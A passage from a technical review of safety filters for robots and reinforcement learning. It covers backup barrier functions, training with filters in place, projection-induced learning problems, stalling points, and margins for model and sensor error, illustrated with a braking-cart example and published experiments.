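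They also simulated a robot in a corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could take refuge in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass and then reached the goal. Gatekeeper simulated up to ten seconds of the ordinary controller followed by twelve seconds of the backup policy, so it relied on an accurate prediction of the obstacle's motion for up to 22 seconds.

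### Backup barrier functions

A backup policy can also define a control barrier function. For each state, the filter simulates the backup policy and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the path or the margin by which the machine ends up inside the known safe set, whichever is smaller. The backup policy succeeds from exactly those states where h ≥ 0, so nobody has to find a formula for h.

To filter an action, the method has to calculate how that action would change the simulated future. Suppose the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. With full braking, at −5 m/s², it would stop after 2 seconds, 2 m from the wall. If it briefly accelerates at u instead, it will be slightly faster throughout the braking that follows, so its predicted position s seconds from now moves towards the wall at s(u + 5) metres per second.

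The barrier condition limits this rate to γ times the predicted distance from the wall at that moment. For the cart, the strictest limit comes from the moment it stops:

2(u + 5) ≤ 2γ.

With γ = 1, the cart must brake at 4 m/s² or more, the same limit as in the earlier calculation with h = d − v²/10.

The filter applies such a condition at many points along the simulated path and, from the actions that satisfy them all, chooses the one closest to the proposed action. Each condition is linear in the action, so finding that action is still a quadratic program. The backup policy's own action satisfies every condition because it leaves the predicted path unchanged, so the program always has a solution within the actuators' limits, provided the machine starts in a state from which the backup policy works.

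The method also avoids the problem of relative degree, because a force applied now changes where the cart will be a second later.

In Kim and colleagues' corridor test, a backup barrier function was more conservative than model predictive shielding. It left the proposed action unchanged only 29% of the time, compared with 55% for shielding and 88% for gatekeeper.

### Learning a better backup policy

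A backup barrier function is limited by the quality of its backup policy, so Yun and colleagues train that policy with reinforcement learning. They call their method PS2-RL (for "provably safe, yet scalable").

One method starts with a small base set of states around a steady condition, such as hovering. A simple linear controller keeps the machine from leaving this set. The set is an ellipsoid, chosen small enough to certify that the controller never exceeds the actuators' limits and the machine stays clear of every failure. In a drone example, the base set extends about half a metre above and below a hovering height of 2 m.

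In the first training phase, the backup policy learns to reach the base set from outside. It receives a reward of βᴺ for arriving safely after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero if it fails on the way. With β = 0.98, the reward is 0.82 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.13 for arriving after 100. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely and quickly, so more states pass the check within the time limit.

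The filter simulates the trained backup policy from each state and relies on it only where the simulation succeeds, so nobody has to prove that the policy always works. A badly trained policy shrinks the safe set without making it unsafe.

In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed while a second network learns the task. The quadratic program is the last layer of this network and corrects every action during training and use. The training algorithm can calculate how changes in the network's output affect the corrected action, so the network learns to perform well within the limits. The safety guarantee holds for any network parameters, even before training. The finished policy can be no better than the best policy that the backup policy can certify, which may be worse than the best safe policy overall.

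### The lane-keeping and drone experiments

Yun and colleagues tested the method in two simulations in which following the target path exactly would break a safety rule. In the first, a vehicle had to follow a wave that swung 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre line. The vehicle had three state variables: sideways position, speed and heading. Even a perfect driver who obeyed the 1.8 m limit would have an average (root-mean-square) sideways error of about 0.35 m.

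In the second, a drone was given a vertical loop to follow that peaked at 3.5 m, but it had to stay below a ceiling at 3 m. Its ten state variables described its position, velocity and orientation.

They compared PS2-RL with seven alternatives, training each with ten random seeds and testing every trained policy in 1,000 runs.

| Method | Sideways error, vehicle | Safe runs, vehicle | Position error, drone | Safe runs, drone |
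|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Standard barrier filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Cost budget, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
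| Cost budget, CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The two methods with a cost budget often broke the rules even with the budget set to zero. Among the methods that were always safe, PS2-RL had the smallest position errors in both tasks. In lane keeping, it was worse at holding the target speed than the version with a hand-designed backup policy, because the reward put more weight on sideways position.

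The standard barrier filter did badly for different reasons in the two tasks. For the vehicle, it used a polynomial barrier found by software, which restricted the policy unnecessarily. For the drone, Yun and colleagues used a high-order barrier function whose condition limited only the thrust. The commands that rotate the drone appear only in higher derivatives of its height, so the filter could not use them to stay below the ceiling. A better-designed barrier might perform closer to PS2-RL, but finding one for ten variables is difficult, and PS2-RL does not need to.

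Model predictive shielding is safe in theory if the machine starts in a state from which the backup policy works. Yun and colleagues attribute its violations in the vehicle task to rapid switching between the learned and backup policies near the edge of the lane.

Much of the improvement over the hand-designed backup policy comes from training it. In the vehicle task, the hand-designed policy reached the base set safely from 23% of the states tested, and the trained policy did so from 33%. For drone states near the ceiling, the figure rose from 36% to 69%.

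In a separate study of the vehicle, Yun and colleagues compared the learned safe set with the maximal safe set computed by reachability analysis. They gave the backup policy three seconds to reach the base set instead of one. The learned set covered 98% of the maximal safe set, but they measured this only at 5 m/s. For the ten-variable drone, finding the maximal safe set requires too much computation, so nobody knows how much of it the method covers.

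When the filter layer was removed after training, all 1,000 of the drone's runs broke through the ceiling, by about half a metre on average. The network had learned to rely on the layer's corrections rather than to stay safe by itself. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it made every run safe, but training with the layer reduced tracking errors by a further 41–45%.

The computing requirements were modest. Training the drone's backup policy took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training its task policy took almost 13 hours. Choosing an action took 0.6 milliseconds. With two walls as well as the ceiling, the number of conditions rose from 110 to 312, but choosing an action took only 0.8 milliseconds, and all runs remained safe. The part of the calculation that depends most on the number of state variables grows with the cube of that number. Doubling the variables from 10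 to 20 would therefore make that part about eight times slower, whereas a grid with 100 points per variable would grow from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ points.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no random disturbances. The simulated machines met this assumption because they followed the same equations as the filter, and Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot. If a real drone's motors were weaker than in the model, it could hit the ceiling during a backup manoeuvre that succeeded in simulation.

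## What does filtering cost in learning and performance?

A filter that keeps a machine safe can also slow it down or leave it stuck before it reaches its goal. Much of this lost performance comes from conservatism, meaning that the filter blocks harmless actions.

One source of conservatism is a safe set smaller than the maximal one. Suppose the cart starts at rest 100 m from the wall and must reach the wall and stop there as quickly as possible, with acceleration and braking of up to 5 m/s². In the maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/10, it can speed up for 50 m and brake for 50 m, which takes 8.9 seconds. A filter based on the smaller set d ≥ v²/5 makes it start braking after 33 m, and the trip takes 11 seconds. No policy can shorten the trip under this filter, because the filter blocks every faster run. Wide disturbance bounds and errors in a latent state can shrink the safe set further.

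A filter can also intervene earlier than necessary. The barrier filter with γ = 1 uses the maximal safe set, but it brakes early and gently, so the cart takes about two seconds to go from 1 m to 10 cm from the wall. A cart that brakes at the last safe moment covers the same distance in 0.4 seconds.

Performance also suffers when the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter refuses, even if every refusal is correct. For example, a car whose policy steers straight at a parked lorry will stop behind it, although it could have changed lanes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent corrections can take a machine far from its intended path. Oh and colleagues mention another problem, chattering (rapid switching), which also occurred with Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum.

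### Why a perfect filter does not lower the best performance

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that none of these losses is inherent in filtering. They treat the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state.

The proof compares two problems. In one, there is no filter, but the agent may choose only safe actions, meaning those that are certain to keep it in the maximal safe set. The best long-term reward it can expect from state s satisfies

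V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)] },

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and β is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the other problem, the agent may propose anything and the filter corrects it:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + β·E[V(s′)] }.

A perfect filter φ(s, a) never outputs an unsafe action, and it can output every safe one because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Maximizing over all proposed actions a behind the filter therefore gives the same value as maximizing over only the safe actions. The discount ensures that each Bellman equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems. A policy within ε of the best reward behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays in place after training.

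This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. It also holds for a filter with a smaller safe set, provided that filter leaves the actions it permits unchanged. The agent can then approach the best policy that this filter permits. For the cart with a filter that enforces d ≥ v²/5, that policy is the 11-second trip, and more training cannot improve on it.

By the same theorem, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges with the filter, as it does with a shield. Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in the maximal safe set, and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. Their result concerns the limit of training and does not establish how quickly the agent converges.

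### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the car receives more reward the faster it follows a circle, and it must not cross the wall around the circle.

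Each observation the car receives has 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid. Oh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a safety value function, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter checks the learned safety value. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback for up to 100 steps, and accepts the action if the car nearly stops without a violation.

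With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations in any of the five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The value-based filter let some violations through because of errors in the network, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods, SAC and CPO. SAC is a standard algorithm that here ended the episode at each violation, and CPO tries to keep violations within a set limit.

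In the Goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as the SAC agent, while the CPO agent needed far more training to catch up. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive attempts, since an agent driving fast in this task can easily hit the wall.

These tests show that a filter does not have to impair learning. They do not directly confirm that the agents reached the best safe performance, because neither filter is perfect and the agents were compared with other learned policies. The violation count also excludes the fallback policy's training, which took two million simulated steps.

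Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extended the theorem to contests between two robots, where each robot's safety also depends on its opponent. They proved that if both robots have perfect filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game (a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone) is also an equilibrium among safe policies. Any safe improvement would pass through the filter unchanged, so it would also be an improvement in the filtered game. The result applies only to opponents that also restrict themselves to safe manoeuvres.

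Wu and colleagues tested the method with four-legged robots that try to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They used the same filter in training and deployment. In simulation, robots trained with learned filters had a higher win rate than those trained with any of eight other safe learning methods.

Other experiments support training with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method for learning a filter alongside the policy and reports that task reward fell when the policy trained without the filter's corrections. Yun and colleagues' drone and vehicle also tracked their paths better after training with the filter layer.

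### Corrections that hide which proposal was better

The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Some types of correction can make this harder. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) compared three types using the same safe sets. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one (chosen at random in the main tests), and projection swaps it for the nearest safe one. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each.

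All three types prevented every violation, and the agents learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection often chose an action at the edge of the permitted range, which tended to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, and after a few unsafe proposals in a row the agent had hardly any choice left. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a barrier function or a predictive filter was already available. However, both tasks are simple, and in both the goal is also the safest place.

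*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, a later paper by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, analyses how projection affects learning. They call the central problem action aliasing, where different actions are projected to the same safe action. For the cart at 12 m and 10 m/s, the barrier filter with γ = 1 replaces gentle braking at 3 m/s², coasting and full acceleration with braking at 4 m/s², so all three earn the same reward. The agent can't learn from that reward that gentle braking was closer to being acceptable.

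How filtering affects training depends on whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the long-term reward of each action. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic estimates the reward for proposed actions. A perfect critic would give coasting and gentle braking the same value, leaving the actor no gradient to follow. In practice, the critic's errors often create enough of a gradient for learning to continue.

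If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, and training must backpropagate through the projection. But a small change in an unsafe proposal may not change the corrected action. For the cart, every unsafe proposal is corrected to −4 m/s², so the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is zero. With several motors, the gradient is lost only in directions perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions, though at a corner it is lost in more directions, and a better critic does not restore it.

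Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same for both arrangements. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that evaluates only states. The updates differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, which the tests below use.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, w‖u − u_safe‖². The cart is then penalised less for gentle braking than for coasting, which restores the missing slope. If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the lost derivative. Designers can instead add the distance directly to the training loss, or train a second critic to predict future penalties. Markgraf and colleagues introduced the second critic, which can move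 proposals into the interior of the safe range, while the direct term moves them only as far as its edge.

The table shows average rewards with TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The columns with remedies use the best of four penalty strengths.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
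| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than the other arrangement in three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. With remedies, it did as well or better, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Rewards also varied widely between runs.

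Penalizing the agent for the filter's corrections can reduce them but doesn't always improve performance. On the quadrotor, the strongest penalty cut corrections from 194 to 46 per run and raised the reward. On the pendulum, where the filter already rarely intervened, the same penalty lowered the average reward from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, the strongest penalty lowered the reward for another algorithm, A2C, from −19.5 to −56.1 and increased corrections from 57 to 100 per run.

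### Stalling points and endless loops

Even a controller that reaches its goal from every starting point may fail once a filter corrects its commands. Suppose a robot on a flat floor is heading for a goal behind a round pillar. When the robot reaches the pillar at the point farthest from the goal, its controller commands it to drive straight ahead. The filter removes all motion into the pillar, which here is the whole command, so the robot stops.

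A slight push to the side often frees the robot, because part of its motion towards the goal then points along the pillar's surface. But a controller may also steer back towards the straight line through the goal and the pillar's centre. If it corrects each metre of sideways error more than three times as fast as each metre of remaining distance, the stalling point becomes stable, and the robot slides into it and gets stuck from a whole region of starting positions.

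Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list two other possible effects of filtering. The machine may circle forever in a limit cycle or move farther and farther away. None of these outcomes violates the safety condition, so the filter doesn't prevent them.

They reduced the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their method adjusts the controller's gains, the constant γ in the barrier condition, and the weights that determine which permitted action counts as nearest. In each round, it simulates runs from 512 starting positions and changes these values to bring the machine closer to its goal, both during the run and at the end. A constraint ensures that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

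| Simulated area | Stalling points before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | One stable, one other | None seen |
| Around one round obstacle | One stable | One unstable |
| Five oval obstacles in a box | Three stable, one unstable | Only unstable ones |

After tuning, the robot reached its goal from every starting position shown in these tests. The remaining point where the robot can get stuck in the second test is unavoidable for this kind of controller. Some starting positions lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous controller must have one in between that leads past it on neither side. Because the point is unstable, a small disturbance is enough to free the robot.

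The method applies to linear systems with linear controllers, and the tests used a point that moves in a plane at whatever velocity the controller commands. Chen and colleagues have not shown that it works for a walking robot or a neural network policy, and it may not remove every stable stalling point.

### Can a trained policy drop its filter?

An agent trained with a filter might learn to stay safe without it. Running without the filter would save computation and avoid needing a precise state estimate, which is hard to obtain on a humanoid robot. Experiments so far are discouraging for agents trained with a filter alone. Violations returned when Carr and colleagues switched off their shield and when Yun and colleagues removed their drone's filter layer.

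Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a barrier filter with an extra reward term during training and then removed the filter. The term is

min(ḣ + γh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, ḣ is the rate of change of h that v would cause, and σ is a constant. The first part penalises the agent by the amount its proposal violates the barrier condition. The rest is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. The filter prevents accidents during training, and the reward term teaches the agent to need fewer corrections.

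The filter adds little computation because it uses a simple model of the robot, such as a point with a commanded velocity, and the formula for a single barrier. It applies the continuous-time condition in a simulator that moves in steps. Yang and colleagues proved that the resulting error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, but for any fixed step length their bound allows h to fall slightly below zero.

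The first test of the method used a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 random environments.

| Used in training | Filter kept afterwards | No filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

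When tested without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one, because nothing in its reward had discouraged unsafe proposals. Most of the success in tests without a filter came from the reward term. Also training with the filter added only 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. The benefit was larger when the robot's motion included random disturbances. The success rate was then 91.7% with both the filter and the reward term, compared with 87.6% with the reward term alone.

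Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and transferred them to the real robot without further training. One barrier function measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another kept the swinging foot from hitting the next stair. The robot located obstacles with a camera and avoided them even when commanded to walk into them. It had no camera information about the stairs and relied on sensing its own body. It climbed steps 30 cm high. When the robot used a policy trained without the barrier terms, it caught its feet on steps of that height and stumbled. With the barrier-trained policy, it also climbed two outdoor staircases with lower steps.

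These runs show that the robot can avoid some hazards without a filter, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them. Without a filter, no component checks the next action, so the induction argument that a filtered robot stays safe no longer applies. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) likewise states that safety methods used only in training can make violations rarer overall but do not ensure that the robot respects its limits in every situation.

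Only observed behaviour remains, and engineers can assess it only statistically. Even 1,000 independent tests without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% under the same conditions. In the point-robot experiment, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, so keeping it improved both performance and safety.

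## What happens when the model of the machine is wrong?

The safety proofs for all these filters hold only if the machine behaves as the filter assumes at every step. One wrong prediction near the boundary can invalidate the guarantee. The filter relies on seven things, any of which could fail on the braking cart.

| The filter relies on | Possible error on the cart | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | The track slopes towards the wall, and the equations leave this out | The computed safe set contains unsafe states |
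| Disturbance bound | Gusts push harder than the assumed limit | The filter approves states from which a gust can force a crash |
| State estimate | The distance sensor reads 1 m too far | The cart brakes 1 m too late |
| Control rate | The computer skips a check | The cart crosses the boundary between checks |
| Actuators | The brakes are weaker than assumed | The action that the filter needs does not exist |
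| Solver | It finishes late or finds no solution | The motors keep an old command or get one that breaks the condition |
| Fallback | The emergency brake has a fault | The monitor approves actions because of a manoeuvre that will not work |

Some errors only make the filter more cautious, such as a sensor that reads 1 m too short.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their water-tank shield is safe only for behaviour that the abstraction allows. If 3 litres flow into the tank in one second, which the abstraction rules out, the shield permits every action from then on, even opening the valve when the tank is nearly full. Designers could use such an inflow to trigger an alarm, since it shows that the abstraction is wrong.

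### The cart on a wet floor

The cart's safe set, d ≥ v²/10, assumes braking of 5 m/s², but on a wet floor the cart might brake at only 4 m/s². If a policy that never brakes brings the cart to the boundary of the set at 10 m/s, 10 m from the wall, the filter then brakes as hard as it can. Over the remaining 10 m, v² falls by 2 × 4 × 10 = 80, from 100 to 20, so the cart hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. No action at the boundary could have prevented the collision, because the cart needed to start braking at least 12.5 m from the wall.

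Designing for 4 m/s² moves the braking point to that mark, which keeps the cart safe on the wet floor but wastes 2.5 m whenever the floor is dry.

A smoother filter may keep the cart safe on the wet floor by luck. With γ = 1, the barrier filter commands no more than about 3.7 m/s² of braking for a cart that coasts in at 10 m/s, which the wet brakes can deliver. But at 20 m/s, the same filter eventually commands more than 4 m/s², and by then the cart is too close to stop.

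### Adding a margin for the worst case

The usual remedy is to assume a limit on the error and tighten the condition to match. For a controller that acts in steps, the barrier condition becomes

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state) + c.

If the real next value of h is never more than c below the predicted one, the original condition holds and so does the full guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses data to certify such a margin. E-values measure statistical evidence and stay valid even if engineers check them after every measurement and stop whenever they like, so they suit a machine that is already running.

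If the margin is too wide, the machine may not be able to do anything useful. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that stood still because its filter overestimated the uncertainty so much. Engineers then tuned the filter to a designer's preferences about the robot's behaviour. The robot walked safely around obstacles after that, but a designer's preferences don't show how large the disturbances can get.

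### When a small error causes only a small violation

Barrier filters have some robustness even if nobody has designed for a particular error. Take a simpler cart whose speed the filter can command directly, with h = d. The barrier condition then limits the commanded speed to γd. If the cart creeps towards the wall up to 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, h satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γh − 0.2,

so it cannot fall below −0.2/γ. With γ = 1, the cart ends up at most 20 cm past the line d = 0, and with γ = 5, at most 4 cm. If the designers draw that line 20 cm in front of the real wall, the cart never goes through the wall in either case.

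*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) developed this idea into a general method. A machine is input-to-state safe if disturbances up to a size δ can push it only into a slightly larger set, which shrinks back to the original safe set as δ goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the worst-case one, because the machine may leave the designers' chosen set, by a distance that depends on an error they may not know.

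Designers can reduce the overshoot by making the filter push harder away from the boundary. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a parameter ε sets the strength of the push, and a smaller ε means a stronger push. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) shows that the overshoot is at most εδ²/(4γ) when α(h) = γh. For the simple cart with γ = 1 and an error of 0.2 m/s, ε = 10 halves the overshoot to 10 cm. However, a cart with no error now stops 10 cm before the line. Because ε can vary with h, the filter can push hard near the boundary and have little effect far from it.

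Wabersich and colleagues show the same pattern on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. With an inaccurate model, the filter let the Segway slightly exceed its limits on tilt and tilt rate. After they corrected the model with recorded data, the Segway stayed within those limits. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests on the humanoid TOCABI, which weighed 102 kg although its model assumed 96 kg. The tests included balancing on one leg and avoiding obstacles while a person steered the robot through a virtual-reality headset.

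All this requires actuators with spare strength, which the wet cart lacks. A filter can also make a machine more sensitive to modelling errors. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) analyses a standard barrier filter that limits an aircraft's pitch rate. Gain and phase margins measure how much extra response or delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Both approached zero while the filter was correcting the controls, so even a small error could make the aircraft oscillate.

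### Sampling, delay and sensor error

For digital filters, *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin to the continuous barrier condition to cover the error that can build up between checks. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a margin proportional to the interval between checks to guarantee safety at all times. If a cart is moving at 10 m/s and accelerating as hard as it can, h = d − v²/10 falls by about 2 m in a tenth of a second but only about 20 cm in a hundredth. Checking ten times as often therefore allows a margin about a tenth as large.

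*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations between checks. It bounds how far the machine can stray from the safe set, and faster sampling reduces that distance.

Delays also use up distance. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command, a cart at 10 m/s travels 2 m before it starts to slow down. If the designers know the delay, the filter can predict the cart's state when the command takes effect and check that state instead. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds its filter around a backup policy and models that policy as the computer will run it, with each command held until the next update.

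Sensor errors call for a similar correction. Suppose the sensors report a distance of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, with possible errors of 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s. A worst-case filter must use 11.9 m and 10.2 m/s. The cart would need 10.4 m to stop from that speed, so its spare distance shrinks from 2 m to 1.5 m. If the filter doesn't account for the error, input-to-state safety may still limit how far the cart goes outside the safe set. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) defines an enlarged safe set whose size depends on the measurement error.

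### Learning the error in flight

A single bound on the model's error across the whole state space has to cover the states where the model is poor, so it is too cautious where the model is accurate. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had a small drone learn a separate bound for each state while it flew. The drone compared its measured acceleration with the model's prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from samples, used the differences to estimate the error at every state. It also gave each estimate a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows farther away. Fisac and colleagues used the 95% interval at each state as the disturbance bound and recomputed the safe set by reachability analysis.

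The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at every state at once can be much lower. Wabersich and colleagues note that a bound valid everywhere usually requires further knowledge, such as how quickly the error can change from state to state, and may be too wide to use.

Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound only has to hold wherever the safety value V equals some level between zero and its current value. The drone moves continuously, so V cannot fall below that level without first reaching it, and there the safe action keeps V from falling further. Checking a whole level took too much computation, so in flight they checked only the current state. If new measurements made it too unlikely that the bound held there, the filter took over. With a chosen probability, this keeps V from falling at that moment, but it gives no guarantee for the rest of the flight.

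In the drone experiments, the model covered only height and vertical speed, and the drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In one test, the drone started in mid-air with an untrained policy that gave no thrust, so it fell. The filter, which used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the model's acceleration error, applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the ground. After about a minute, the policy was roughly following its target path, and the drone had not crashed.

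In another test, the drone replaced its cautious starting bound after 10 seconds of flight. This was too little data, and the new safe set was too large. The drone soon measured errors close to the new bound, so the filter kept it away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the drone went back to following its path.

Another test used a fan on the floor, switched on during a flight. A drone that checked its bound on the model's error detected the unexpected force and stayed away from the area. Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, although its bound of ±2 m/s² had amply covered the error in still air.

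Recomputing the safe set takes time. In simulations with a ten-variable quadcopter in wind, Herbert and colleagues needed 206.6 seconds on average for each update. Until the new set is ready, the quadcopter retreats to a smaller part of the old one, where the measurements are still consistent with the old bound.

The data can be inaccurate. The method needs accelerations, which engineers often calculate from changes in measured speed, and this calculation amplifies sensor noise. On Segway data, Wabersich and colleagues found that taking simple differences between measurements accumulated nearly twice as much error as using a smoothed curve. But smoothing can remove real, fast effects.

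### A margin from held-out data

Conformal prediction sets a margin without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Engineers collect N prediction errors that they did not use to fit the model and sort them by size. For a chosen failure probability α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 2,000 and α = 0.05, this is the 1,901st. The next error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the old and new errors are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new error is no more likely to be the largest than any of the others.

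In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) built a filter around such a margin. Their Koopman model describes a robot by its ordinary state variables plus 32 nonlinear functions of them, and uses a linear equation to predict how all of these change. They fitted the equation to 10,000 random transitions. Because the equation is linear in the action, the filter is a quadratic program even if the robot's dynamics are nonlinear. They set the margin, ρ, to the 95th percentile of the errors in predicting h on another 2,000 transitions.

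Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that exchangeability usually fails here. The calibration data come from a robot that moves at random, whereas a trained robot moves faster and visits other states. Even if exchangeability held, the guarantee would cover only one step at a time. To cover 1,000 steps and two barriers with 98% confidence, their calculation requires a failure probability of 0.00001 per step. With 2,000 calibration errors, the formula then selects the 2,001st smallest, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is enough. They estimate that roughly 100,000 calibration errors would be needed.

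The table shows the share of time steps that violated the limit, averaged over three training runs. The comparison methods use the same learning algorithm without a filter. The last column gives the better of two versions, one with a penalty for violations and one with a cost budget.

| Task | Margin ρ | No protection | Koopman filter | Penalty or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 20.4% |
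| Following a path with the cart and pole | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Hovering drone | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Drone following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Two-legged Walker with a speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 3.3% |
| HalfCheetah runner with a speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

The zero violation counts warrant caution. Kushwaha and Biron also report an average safety cost, which was 9.6 in the balancing task both with and without the filter. If the filter had removed all violations, one would expect the cost to fall, so the two measures may not count the same thing.

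The filter clearly failed on the two running robots, and HalfCheetah also lost 70% of its reward. The robots' feet strike the ground and change their speed abruptly, which the linear model predicts badly, so the margin ρ is large. With a margin this large, the motors often cannot meet the condition. The filter then uses slack, which lets the action miss the condition by some amount, with a penalty. Slack ensures that the motors always get a command, but the guarantee lapses whenever the filter uses it. Wabersich and colleagues warn that a machine in this situation may never return to its safe set.

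Kushwaha and Biron offer a second explanation, that any action meets the condition once h is far below zero, but this seems inconsistent with their numbers. With η = 0.9, a Walker at h = −7.8 would have to get back to about −0.08 in a single step, so weak motors seem the more likely cause. Their most useful finding may be that engineers can calculate ρ before training to check whether the filter could work at all.

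### Needing data from the places to avoid

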